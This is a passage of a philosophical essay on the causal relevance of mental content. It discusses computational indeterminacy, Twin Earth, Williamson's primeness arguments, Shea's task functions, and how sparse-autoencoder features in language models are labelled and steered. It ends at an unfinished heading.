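Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept that computation is insensitive to content but deny that content is therefore irrelevant, and so reject the third premise. Their reason is *computational indeterminacy*, the fact that one physical state can realise several formal structures.

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives the example of an electronic gate with two input channels and one output, each carrying a high voltage (H, 7 to 10 volts), a medium one (M, 4 to 6) or a low one (L, 0 to 3). The output is H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. To treat the gate as a logic gate, we have to sort the three levels into two digits. We can count H as 1 and both M and L as 0, or count both H and M as 1 and L as 0. The order of the inputs makes no difference,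 so six cases cover everything the gate does.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If M counts as 0 | If M counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The two columns on the right never contradict themselves, and they reduce to the truth tables for two different functions:

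| First input | Second input | AND (M counts as 0) | OR (M counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works because the output is always the median of the two inputs and M. If M counts as 0, the median is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. If M counts as 1, the median is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR.

The same can happen in larger devices. Block described a device that adds two one-digit binary numbers using an AND gate and an XOR gate, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Shagrir shows that a device made of suitable three-level gates can add in this way under one grouping, but under the other it consists of two OR gates and doesn't add. This is much weaker than the claim, which Hilary Putnam and John Searle made in different forms, that almost any physical object implements almost any program,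 because both groupings here use the gates' actual voltages and describe the gates correctly. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) argue in *The indeterminacy of computation* that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics don't determine which function it computes.

Shagrir argues that content determines which grouping applies. If L and M both represent zero and H represents one, the gate computes AND. If M represents one instead, the gate computes OR. The particular contents don't matter as long as we know which voltages share a content, so replacing zero and one with apples and oranges throughout would leave an AND gate an AND gate. This fits the calculator example, in which changing the content did not change the calculation. Content affects which computation the gate performs, although no step of the computation responds to content.

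This leads fairly directly to the claim that content is causally relevant. If the gate's computing AND helps explain what a larger system does, and content makes it true that the gate computes AND, then content seems to belong in the explanation. Harbecke and Shagrir take no position on how such higher-level causes relate to physical ones.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst reply that the gate has a more basic computational structure, which its three-level table describes completely, so nobody has to choose between AND and OR. Shagrir objects that a sensor with three levels could then never be computationally equivalent to one with two, even if both did their job by computing AND. We would have to reclassify a gate if we discovered that it responds differently to 1 volt and 2 volts. Dewhurst concedes that his view, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems compute the same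 thing.

Even if Shagrir is right, his argument gives content only a limited role. Suppose M stops representing zero and starts representing one, while the gate and everything connected to it stay physically the same. The gate now computes OR, but it emits the same voltages as before. The change of content alters the correct description of what the gate does, but it doesn't alter any movement that the gate's output causes. Content makes a difference only if we describe the effect in a way that already depends on how the voltages are grouped, for instance as the production of a 1.

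The difference between H2O and XYZ also plays no role in the argument. If every state in Oscar's brain that represents something about water has a counterpart in Twin Oscar's that represents the same thing about XYZ, then the same states share contents in both brains, so the two brains perform the same computations. Duplicates would compute different things only if their surroundings gave them different patterns of shared content. Shagrir's earlier paper, *Content, Computation and Externalism*, adapts Martin Davies's example, in which identical components work out visual depth in one creature and properties of sounds in another. On Shagrir's view, these components might compute different functions.

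### An arm with two sensors

Shagrir makes a related argument in his comments on Egan's 2025 book. Egan holds that content is only a gloss, but if content determines *which* mathematical function a system computes, the function seems to be part of the gloss too.

His example is a simpler gate with two voltages, high and low. Its output is high if at least one input is high. The inputs come from pressure sensors on the left and right of an artificial arm's grip, and the output controls whether the arm moves. In the first scenario, pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm. In the second, pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm.

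| Pressure on | First scenario | Arm | Second scenario | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both sides | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |
| left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | stays still |
| right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | stays still |
| neither side | low, low → low | stays still | high, high → high | stays still |

Shagrir says we would explain the first arm by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second by saying that it computes AND. The gate is the same in both, so something outside it must make the difference. He proposes that this is what the voltages represent. High voltages represent pressure in one scenario, and low voltages represent it in the other.

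In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the external facts that matter here are causal, not semantic. They concern which voltages reach the gate when something presses on the sensors. How the gate responds to a given voltage is an internal fact, which its causal organisation determines. Once we specify how the gate behaves under the different voltages, she says, its computational description is fully determinate. We may add that a high voltage represents pressure, but this neither explains the arm's movement nor determines what the gate computes.

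Egan is right about the movement. We can predict everything the arm does from the table without knowing what any voltage represents. But Shagrir asked what makes OR the correct function, and knowing the voltages does not quite settle that. The first arm moves if there is pressure on the left *or* the right, and it stays still if there is no pressure on the left *and* none on the right. These are two ways of stating the same fact, and whether we call the function OR or AND depends on whether we let 1 stand for pressure or for its absence. Egan could say that this choice is a gloss and that the explanation lies in the pattern both statements describe. But the mathematical function would then matter less to her theory than she usually suggests.

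She can't say the same about the gate with three voltages, where the two groupings ignore different physical differences. But another causal fact, how the next component responds to the gate's output, can help her choose between them. If that component is a motor that responds only to voltages above 6.5, the difference between M and L doesn't affect the arm, and AND is the useful description. If the motor responds to any voltage above 3.5, the useful description is OR. An experimenter could find out which by raising the gate's output from L to M and watching the arm. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, argue that scientists' usual methods of confirming hypotheses can single out one computational description despite indeterminacy.

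To decide between Egan and Shagrir, we need a case in which causal connections and content favour different groupings. Suppose that M and H both represent pressure, but the motor has worn out and now responds only to H. If we group states by content, the gate still computes OR and the motor fails to respond to some of its outputs. If we group them by what moves the arm, the gate and motor together now implement AND. A mechanic looking for the fault will prefer the first description, but the second is enough to predict the arm's movements. So content has a better claim to a role in explaining malfunction than in explaining movement, and Egan already allows that one purpose of a gloss is to let us speak of mistakes.

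The dispute between Egan and Shagrir also depends on what gives a state its content. In the examples in his earlier paper, Shagrir assumes that a mental state represents whatever causes it to vary. If so, the causal facts Egan cites are what give the voltages their content, and she and Shagrir disagree mainly about whether a theory that uses those facts thereby uses content. If content depends on something more, such as a history of learning, we can compare two gates that have the same causal connections now but acquired them in different ways. Shagrir's position would gain support if scientists had good reason to say that the two gates compute different functions, and Egan's would gain support if they did not.

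*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) reverses Shagrir's order of explanation. It also explains computation in terms of interventions, but it holds that the content of a system's states depends on which algorithm the system implements. Content therefore can't determine which algorithm that is, and the most obvious alternative is causal facts of the kind Egan describes.

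## Broadly described behaviour and explanations of success

When Oscar and Twin Oscar stretch out their arms, Oscar is trying to get water and Twin Oscar is trying to get XYZ. The difference between their beliefs has so far added nothing to the explanation of how their arms move, but it may explain their *broad behaviour*. This is behaviour described by its relation to the environment, such as fetching water as opposed to moving an arm. On one proposal, Oscar's neural states explain the movement of his arm, and his belief about water explains his attempt to get water.

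Most of the behaviour people ask about is broadly described. Williamson's examples in *Where Did It Come From?* (2022) are why a woman flipped a wasp out of the window and why Napoleon invaded Russia. The answers are also broad, since they say only that she believed the wasp could sting her and that he believed Russia was militarily weak.

### Trying to get water and getting it

Suppose each twin is either at home or has just arrived on the other's planet, and he reaches for a glass of the local liquid.

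| Who reaches | Where | What he tries to get | What he gets | Does he get what he wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | Earth | H2O | H2O | yes |
| Oscar | Twin Earth | H2O | XYZ | no |
| Twin Oscar | Earth | XYZ | H2O | no |
| Twin Oscar | Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ | yes |

Which liquid a man gets when he reaches for a glass depends only on where he is. Twin Oscar has never had a thought about H2O, but if he reaches for a glass on Earth, he gets a mouthful of it. So to explain why someone gets water, we need to know his inner state and what liquid is in the glass, but not which liquid his belief is about.

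What a man *tries* to get does depend on the content of his beliefs and desires. But the vending machine shows how little this may mean. Let the effect be that the machine accepts a *genuine quarter*, and not just that it accepts the disc:

accepts a genuine quarter = accepts the disc, and the disc came from the mint

If the disc had come from a forger's workshop, the machine would not have accepted a genuine quarter, so origin now makes a difference that shape no longer screens off. Yet the machine works exactly as before. The disc's origin satisfies half of the description by itself, before the disc reaches the slot. Similarly, Oscar's movement counts as an attempt to get water and not XYZ because of the desire and belief behind it, so the description of the effect already includes its cause.

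Gibbons (2001), in *Knowledge in Action*, agrees that whether wanting water leads to different behaviour from wanting XYZ depends on how one classifies behaviour. But he denies that a conceptual connection between a mental state and an action rules out a causal one. When someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, infers that q, the contents of these beliefs are conceptually connected, but the reasoning is still a causal process.

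Gibbons is right about reasoning, and his point counts against Fodor's test for conceptual connections. But it doesn't show that the content that differs between duplicates contributes to the process, because Twin Oscar's brain goes through the same stages to reach a conclusion about XYZ. A fairer test needs an effect, such as whether a car stops, that we can describe without mentioning the content of the belief that led to it.

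### Actions that need the world's cooperation

Alice stops her car at a red light, but her duplicate, whose car has faulty brakes, does not. If this meant that psychology could explain only why Alice pressed the pedal, the same reasoning would rule out explaining even that, since the pedal might have been stuck. It would also rule out explaining the movement of her leg, since someone might have glued her shoe to the floor. Gibbons continues this reasoning until psychology can explain only Alice's *trying* to stop the car. It could then never explain why people stop at red lights, pay the rent or feed themselves.

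Stich's restriction on behaviour has the same problem. He counted performing a weld as something a person and his replica would both do in the same setting. In Gibbons's example, Wilbur performs a weld but his replica, whose torch is clogged, does not, so what the two men have in common can't by itself explain why Wilbur succeeded.

An obvious remedy is to mention the setting separately, in laws of the form "anyone in mental state M and setting S will do A". Gibbons objects that to fill in S we would have to know about torches for welding and brakes for stopping a car, so psychologists would have to study practically everything. We can avoid this by saying that the person's beliefs about how to do the thing are *true*. In another of his examples, Marcia stops a motorcycle by squeezing a lever, and Greg stops a station wagon by pressing a pedal. An explanation that mentions only levers or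 only pedals covers just one of them, but both stopped partly because they had true beliefs about how to stop.

This sounds like a program explanation. The truth of Greg's belief ensures that something will slow the wheels when he presses the pedal, though it doesn't itself act on them. Duplicates can also differ in whether their beliefs are true, as Alice's case shows, and any bystander could see the resulting difference.

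Truth may be causally relevant even though it is a relation between a belief and the world. Gibbons describes a pool table that keeps every ball except the white one, which rolls back out. Suppose the white ball is heavier than the others and sets off a spring as it passes. To find out whether its weight or its mass matters, we could take the table to the Moon, where the ball would have the same mass but be too light to set off the spring. So its weight matters, although weight depends on the pull of the planet underneath. The planet acts at the time of the effect, and so do Alice's brakes, but the chemistry of the lakes where Oscar grew up does not.

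### Matching and tracking

Yablo gives an example in which the truth of someone's beliefs is a better candidate for a cause than the beliefs themselves. A contestant wins a prize on a game show because most of what he believes about snack food is correct. He would still have won if the questions had been different, or if the facts about snacks and his beliefs about them had both been different. His particular beliefs and the corresponding facts, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty, are therefore out of proportion to the effect, which depended on whether the beliefs matched the facts.

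Catching a ball has the same structure. Suppose a ball is equally likely to come down in any of ten places, and a fielder who can't see it runs to one of them at random. She catches it if she is in the right place.

| What we know | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|
| she runs to place 3 | 10% |
| the ball comes down at place 3 | 10% |
| she runs to where the ball comes down | 100% |

If we know that she and the ball are both at place 3, we can also be certain that she catches it, but the number 3 is an unnecessary detail because she would also have caught the ball at place 7.

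It is less clear that this gives any role to *content*. Suppose the fielder runs to place 3 because she correctly estimates that the ball will land there. The match that matters is between where she ran and where the ball came down, and we can state it without mentioning that her estimate was correct. If her estimate had been about place 7 but had still sent her to place 3, she would have caught the ball even though the estimate was wrong. So the accuracy of an estimate explains a catch only in a player whose estimates send her to the places they are about. Most players are like that, presumably partly because they have practised.

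Sometimes a match at one moment isn't enough. Yablo compares seeing a ball with merely having an experience as of a ball where there is in fact one. Someone who sees the ball can keep having accurate experiences of it as it moves, which Yablo calls *tracking*, and this helps them catch it. As with the glass that slid away from Oscar's hand, we can use this relation to the environment to predict the player's movements, not only to decide how to describe them.

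In another example, which Yablo takes from Williamson, a man keeps digging because he *knows* that a mine contains gold. If he merely had a true belief, he might have inferred it from the false information that there was gold in one particular spot. On finding no gold there, he would probably drop the belief and stop digging.

### Conditions that do not divide in two

Matching is a prime condition, a notion Williamson made important in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A condition is *narrow* if duplicates never differ in it, and *environmental* if two situations with the same surroundings never differ in it. A condition is *composite* if it is the conjunction of a narrow condition and an environmental one, and *prime* otherwise. For example, having a fever while it is raining is composite, because the fever is inside the patient and the rain is outside.

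To see that matching is prime, let the fielder expect the ball on the left or on the right.

| Situation | She expects it | It goes | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | left | left | yes |
| β | right | right | yes |
| γ | left | right | no |

Suppose that matching were the conjunction of a narrow condition N and an environmental condition E.

1. There is a match in α, so N holds in α. The fielder is internally the same in γ, so N holds there too.
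2. There is a match in β, so E holds in β. The surroundings are the same in γ, so E holds there too.
3. Both N and E therefore hold in γ, so there should be a match in γ.

But there is no match in γ, so no such N and E exist.

Williamson uses the same form of argument to show that knowing is prime. Suppose that an election was rigged and that Ann and Ben have both told you so. In α, Ann saw it happen and Ben made it up, and you remember only what Ann said. In β, Ben saw it happen and Ann made it up, and you remember only what Ben said. In both cases, you know that the election was rigged. In a third case, you have your internal state from α and the surroundings from β. You remember only what Ann said, and she made it up, so you have a true belief but no knowledge.

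Williamson holds that believing is prime too. In case α, a person has met tigers in the mountains and has forgotten meeting some lookalikes, "schmigers", in the jungle. In case β, the animals have swapped places, and the person has forgotten the encounter in the mountains instead. In both cases, the person believes that tigers growl. But someone with the memories of α in the surroundings of β remembers only schmigers, and so believes that schmigers growl.

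The argument does not depend on any theory about what the narrow part would be, as *Williamson's proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004) explains. The strongest narrow condition that knowing something guarantees is being an internal duplicate of somebody who knows it, and the strongest environmental condition is having surroundings like those of somebody who knows it. If a person can meet both conditions without knowing it, then no combination of a narrow condition and an environmental condition is equivalent to knowing it.

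If mental states are prime, we can't replace them in explanations with an internal part and a separate external part. But the argument works by recombination, taking the inside of one situation and the outside of another, and many theories don't allow this. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, consider a view like Fodor's, on which believing that tigers growl requires an inner representation φ that plays the role of a belief and *also* means that tigers growl:

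$$\exists \varphi\,\bigl(\text{Role}(\varphi) \wedge \text{Means}(\varphi)\bigr)$$

The same φ must meet both requirements. It isn't enough for each to be met separately, just as a room can contain a Frenchman and a bald man without containing a bald Frenchman. In the recombined case, the person's one remembered representation is connected with schmigers and not tigers, so the theory correctly implies that they do not believe that tigers growl. Such a theory divides belief into an internal and an external factor, but these factors can't vary independently. According to Magnus and Cohen, Williamson admits that his argument doesn't apply to theories of this kind, but he doubts that their internal factors would meet the needs of psychology.

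It is also unclear how much primeness matters to explanation. The match between fielder and ball is prime, but every instance of it consists of an internal fact and an external one, either left with left or right with right. An explanation of a particular catch that mentions both facts leaves nothing out. But the condition that Oscar has as many teeth as there are ducks on a certain pond is also prime, and it explains nothing about him. Jackson (2009), in *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation*, argues that knowing and remembering are composite rather than prime. People in deep comas know nothing because they are in the wrong internal state, and nobody knows that all swans are white because some are black. Jackson concludes that knowing and remembering still have distinctive roles in causal explanations of behaviour. If so, a defender of such explanations does not need the argument about primeness.

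### Why the burglar keeps looking

Williamson also has an argument from probability, which would matter even if knowing were composite. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although he is more likely to be caught the longer he stays. Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, quotes Williamson's explanation that the burglar knew, when he entered, that there was a diamond in the house. True belief would explain his persistence less well. If someone had told him that the diamond was under the bed when it was in a drawer, he would have believed truly that there was a diamond in the house, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed.

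Williamson measures how closely a condition K goes with an action A by the *correlation coefficient*. For conditions that either hold or do not, it is

$$\rho = \bigl[P(A \mid K) - P(A \mid \text{not } K)\bigr]\sqrt{\frac{P(K)\,P(\text{not } K)}{P(A)\,P(\text{not } A)}}$$

The part in square brackets is the difference that K makes to the probability of A. The square root scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The following example uses 100 invented burglaries.

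| State of the burglar on entering | Burglaries | Searches that last all night |
|---|---|---|
| knows there is a diamond | 30 | 28 |
| believes it truly without knowing it | 10 | 2 |
| neither | 60 | 3 |

The search lasts all night in 33 cases. For knowledge, P(A | K) is 28/30 and P(A | not K) is 5/70, so

$$\rho = \left(\frac{28}{30} - \frac{5}{70}\right)\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{0.33 \times 0.67}} \approx 0.84$$

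True belief covers both the 30 burglars who know and the 10 who don't, and 30 of these 40 persist. Its correlation with persisting is therefore

$$\rho = \left(\frac{30}{40} - \frac{3}{60}\right)\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{0.33 \times 0.67}} \approx 0.73$$

Knowledge is the better predictor because only two of the ten burglars with mere true belief persist. If nine of the ten had persisted, the correlation would have been 0.71 for knowledge and 0.88 for true belief. So the argument depends on how often people abandon mere true beliefs, which varies from case to case.

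Magnus and Cohen accept that knowledge may sometimes predict an action better than true belief does, but they think that having a true belief that will survive scrutiny predicts it at least as well as knowledge. Suppose that the burglars whose true beliefs survived the night are exactly the 28 who knew and persisted and the 2 who persisted because they were right by luck and never found out. Since 3 of the other 70 also persisted, the correlation between having such a belief and persisting is 0.93. This condition excludes the two burglars who knew but gave up, perhaps because misleading evidence persuaded them that the diamond had gone.

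Magnus and Cohen give the same answer to another of Williamson's cases, in which a celebrity commits a murder and then sets out to kill the witnesses. Williamson suggests that she needs to kill only those who *know* she did it, since the others would not stand up to cross-examination. Magnus and Cohen reply that she has reason to fear any witness whose story will hold up, whether or not that witness knows she did it.

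Magnus and Cohen argue that "will survive scrutiny" doesn't explain the burglar's persistence by describing what happens later, because whatever will make the belief last is already present when he enters. Logins objects that the phrase is ambiguous. If it means that the belief is stubborn, it doesn't cover all the relevant cases, since many people who know things are not stubborn about them. If it means that the belief is safe from whatever future inquiry may bring, it sounds like another name for knowledge. But a belief can last until morning without being safe from *every* possible inquiry. The table uses four burglars to distinguish the two conditions.

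Jens Kipper proposes a simpler rival explanation, that the burglar goes on believing all night that there is a diamond. This belief correlates with the search better than knowledge does, partly because knowledge can be lost in more ways than belief. Logins replies that a state can accompany an action without causing it, as when someone digests lunch while walking round the office. The comparison is unfair, because the burglar's belief at two o'clock is a plausible cause of his looking in another drawer at five past. However, Williamson had asked what about the situation *when the burglar entered* led to the long search. A belief that lasts all night doesn't answer that question, and the burglar's having known about the diamond from the start helps to explain why the belief lasted.

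That is a reason to mention knowledge, but it doesn't make knowledge a further cause. In *Williamson on Knowledge, Action, and Causation*, Steglich-Petersen (2005) grants that knowledge is sometimes essential to the power of a causal explanation, but denies that Williamson has shown knowledge itself to be a causal factor.

*Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality* (Molyneux 2007) uses cases like Twin Earth to argue that broad mental states are causally inert. Logins describes two of them. In one, an accidental duplicate replaces the burglar on the way to the house. In the other, somebody removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. Neither burglar knows that there is a diamond in the house, but both search all night. Logins replies that knowledge can explain some long searches without explaining all of them. That is true, but the cases still show that the burglar's internal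 state would have had the same effects at the door without his knowledge.

The burglars Williamson himself contrasts are not duplicates, since the one who gives up had expected to find the diamond under the bed. If the diamond had been there, a duplicate of that burglar would have known there was a diamond in the house, and he would have found it and left within five minutes.

A fairer comparison would be between two duplicate burglars who are each told by an informant that there is a diamond in the house. One informant has seen it, and the other is guessing and happens to be right. At midnight the burglar whose informant guessed finds papers showing that the informant has never been inside, and he leaves. The burglars are in the same local state when they enter, and they behave differently because they later receive different inputs. Whether each burglar knows at the start that there is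 a diamond in the house helps predict those inputs. If there were no papers to find, both burglars would stay.

Gibbons's cases of luck are similar. Cindy buys a lottery ticket because she falsely believes that someone has rigged the lottery in her favour, and she wins. Her belief that she will win if she buys a ticket is true, but she does not win *intentionally*, as she would have if she had known of a real plot. The prize is the same either way, but someone who wins by knowing how can be expected to do it again.

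### Success at a task

Nicholas Shea bases his theory of content on success that systems achieve repeatedly. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013) concedes that one could describe all of a system's internal transitions and movements without mentioning content, and that content does not alter this causal story. Content instead helps to explain how the system deals with its surroundings.

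Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines more exactly the outcomes that need explaining. An outcome is *robust* if the system reaches it from many starting points and despite obstacles. It is *stabilised* if producing it in the past helped create or preserve the system's tendency to produce it, through natural selection, through learning, or by keeping the system going. If an outcome is both robust and stabilised, producing it is what Shea calls a *task function* of the system. He also allows task functions to come from deliberate design.

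His simplest example is a vehicle that moves along a line and needs to recharge its battery at a place T. It has an internal register r that varies with its position, and another, t, with a fixed value. The difference between them drives the wheels:

$$\delta = t - r$$

Suppose T is at 10 metres, t is 10, r equals the vehicle's position, and the vehicle moves by half of δ each second. If it starts at 2 metres, it goes to 6, 8, then 9, getting ever closer to 10. If it starts at 16, it goes to 13, 11.5, then 10.75. If someone pushes it aside, it comes back. Now suppose a fault makes r too high by 3. Then δ is zero when the vehicle is at 7 metres, so it stops there and its battery runs down. On Shea's account, the vehicle normally reaches T because r and δ correctly represent where it is and how far it has to go, and it fails when r misrepresents its position.

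Stopping at 7 metres counts as a *failure* because of the vehicle's history. Shea points out that if a similar vehicle came together by chance, as Swampman did, and its registers then changed so that it no longer went to T, nothing would settle whether it had failed at its old task or succeeded at a new one. The history also explains *why* the vehicle reliably reaches T, while its internal components and their relations to things outside explain *how*. Dretske also appealed to history, but to explain why an internal state causes a movement, whereas Shea wants to explain why a system reaches a goal by many different movements.

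Shea's theory gives some differences between duplicates an explanatory role. Suppose that r responds to brightness. One vehicle is in a laboratory with a lamp at one end, where brightness varies with distance from the lamp. Its duplicate climbs up and down a cable in a lake, where brightness varies with depth, and recharges ten metres below the surface. The registers and motors of the two machines go through the same states, but one machine reliably reaches a certain distance from the lamp and the other a certain depth. On Shea's theory, r represents distance in the first and depth in the second. We can describe what each machine achieves without mentioning what r represents, so this differs from including the mint in the description of what a vending machine does. But the theory helps no more than Dretske's with the difference between H2O and XYZ, because a merely chemical difference between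 the two power sources would not affect how either machine reached its goal.

A task can also settle how we should divide a machine's states into vehicles of content. Shea's 2013 paper describes a device that takes two sets of shapes. It cuts each shape in the first set into as many equal parts as there are shapes in the second, does the reverse for the second set, and merges the resulting parts in pairs. Suppose the first set has 2 shapes with a total area of 12 square centimetres, and the second has 3 shapes with a total area of 18. The output is 6 shapes with a total area of 30, so the device has both multiplied 2 by 3 and added 12 to 18. If a teacher uses it to help children learn their multiplication tables, it is a multiplier, and the relevant property is the number of shapes. It is an adder if a printer uses it to estimate how much ink two patterns will need, and the relevant property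 is then area. A fault that shrank every shape slightly would make the printer's estimates wrong but would not affect the teacher's use of the device.

Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, argues that Shea has not shown that content is real. Shea compares explanations that cite content with chains of local causes, which Salay calls straw men. A detailed enough description of anything loses its larger patterns, and nobody explains a general feature of tables by listing the molecules in one of them. A better rival would be dynamical systems theory, which describes how quantities in a system and its surroundings change together and can explain goal-directed behaviour without mentioning representation.

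Shea's own vehicle supports this objection. If x is its position in metres, and r equals x, then

$$x_{\text{new}} - 10 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 10)$$

The vehicle's distance from the power source halves every second, wherever it starts and however often someone pushes it. This explanation is fully general without attributing content to r. But it assumes that r equals x, and Shea constructs content partly from such correlations between internal states and the world. He could therefore say that the equation omits the word "represents" but keeps most of what the word stands for. Egan would take the same observation to show that the word is a gloss.

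Salay also argues that only the vehicles cause the behaviour. Philosophers who regard content as merely a useful description, such as Daniel Dennett, agree that the physical mechanisms are real, so pointing to those mechanisms doesn't show that they really have content. Shea answers that content consists of real relations between a system's parts and its surroundings, which exist whether or not anyone finds them useful. That makes content real but doesn't give it causal power, and by his own account the internal causal explanation is complete without it. He also rejects the demand that content be indispensable, and asks only that it improve our explanations.

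Errors are the best place to look for such an improvement. Shea considers a visual system that first represents the colour and motion of small patches and then combines them to work out how whole surfaces are moving. If it gets a patch's colour wrong, it will probably get the surface's motion wrong too, but if information flows only forwards, a mistake about the surface will not affect the patches. An engineer with a wiring diagram could also predict which later states a faulty early state would disturb. To work out that the system now took two surfaces for one, or which of its tasks it was about to fail, she would also need to know what its states normally correspond to in the outside world.

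## Explaining neural networks by what their features represent

Engineers can read the strength, or *weight*, of every connection in an artificial neural network, record the activity of every unit, change any of these numbers and run the network again. Even with this access, researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks produce their outputs, explain those outputs by what parts of the network represent. For example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sometimes appears to react emotionally, and reports internal representations of emotion concepts in the model.

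The basic unit of such explanations is the *feature*, but researchers use the word in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of internal unit called features, including single neurons and directions in a network's activity. Researchers also apply the word to properties of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that using the word for both confuses a vehicle (the internal unit) with its content (what the unit represents). It is clearer to keep "feature" for the internal unit and to call the researchers' description of its content a "label".

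### Finding, labelling and altering a feature

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates the probability of each possible next token. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token so far. A feature is usually a direction in the space of these vectors.

Researchers looking for a specific property of the input can train a *probe*, a separate classifier, to predict that property from the activation vectors. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents it.

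A *sparse autoencoder* finds features that nobody chose in advance. In a common version, it turns an activation vector a into a longer list f and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\; Wa + b) \qquad \hat{a} = Df + b'$$

Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to make the following quantity small:

$$|a - \hat{a}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original. The second keeps most numbers in f at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in f is how active that feature is.

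To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. If those texts are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature gets the label "Golden Gate Bridge". To find out what the feature does, researchers then *steer* the network, which means adding k times the feature's direction d to the activation vector:

$$a' = a + kd$$

Suppose a is (2, 1), d is (0, 1) and k is 3, so that a′ is (2, 4). If a unit in the next layer multiplies its two inputs by 0.5 and 1 and adds the results, its total rises from 2 to 5. The size of this change depends on k, d and the later weights, but not on which texts activate the feature, so the feature's label does not guarantee what effects it will have.

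Experiments confirm that what activates a feature can differ from what it does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) examined features in Google's Gemma 2 models by identifying the tokens that each would favour if its direction fed straight into the output. A feature has a high *input score* if these tokens match what activates it, and a high *output score* if they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores steered the models much better. Those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the intended topic. A preliminary post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) similarly reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

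Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, object that researchers usually check a feature's label by steering that feature alone, at one typical strength. They varied the strength and compared single features with sets of features and with random directions. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, and repeated the random-direction comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some features had the label "AI self-disclaimer", based on the texts that activated them. Steering these features instead made Qwen switch to a contemplative voice and Gemma write as "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label described when the features were active but not what changing them would do.

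They also found three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them did not impair performance on unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. Someone who had tested the features only one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

Steering also usually changes more than one feature. Adding k times d changes the activity along any other direction e by k(d · e), where e has length 1. This change is zero only if d and e are at right angles, and a network with more features than dimensions can't have all its feature directions at right angles to each other. Steering is therefore often not an intervention on a single feature in Woodward's strict sense. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to forecast such side effects from statistics like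 how often features are active together. Effects also vary with the prompt, and according to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), they are sometimes the opposite of what researchers intended.

### Two networks with the same weights

Even a clean alteration of a feature changes its vehicle, the internal state that carries the content. Steering the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature replaces some numbers in a computer's memory with others. If the output changes, those numbers affect it, but the change doesn't show whether it also matters that the feature represents a bridge. To test that, we would have to change what the feature represents while leaving the numbers as they are.

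Suppose engineers on Earth train a language model on everything written in English before 1750, and engineers on Twin Earth do the same. The two collections match letter for letter, but one consists of texts by people who drank H2O and the other of texts by people who drank XYZ. Both models start with the same weights $\theta_0$ and read the texts in the same order. At each step, training changes the weights by

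$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\, g(\theta_n, T_n)$$

where $T_n$ is the next batch of text, g gives the direction in which the model's error on that text rises fastest, and η is again the step size. Since $\theta_0$ and every $T_n$ are the same on both planets, so are all the later weights. The models then have the same activations for every prompt, and a sparse autoencoder trained in the same way finds the same features in both. The texts that activate a given feature are the same, and steering it has the same effects.

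One of these features is active whenever the text mentions water. If externalism applies to language models, this feature represents H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, and no experiment on the networks themselves could reveal the difference. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers considers a similar pair of thinkers who have no senses and work only with language. He sees no obvious reason why what a language model's words refer to, if anything, could not depend on its environment in the same way. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he concludes that, if so, interpreting a model's beliefs would require information about its surroundings as well as its computations. Researchers could include that information or use only narrow content, which Chalmers thinks may be enough for many of their purposes.

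### Black discs and my discs

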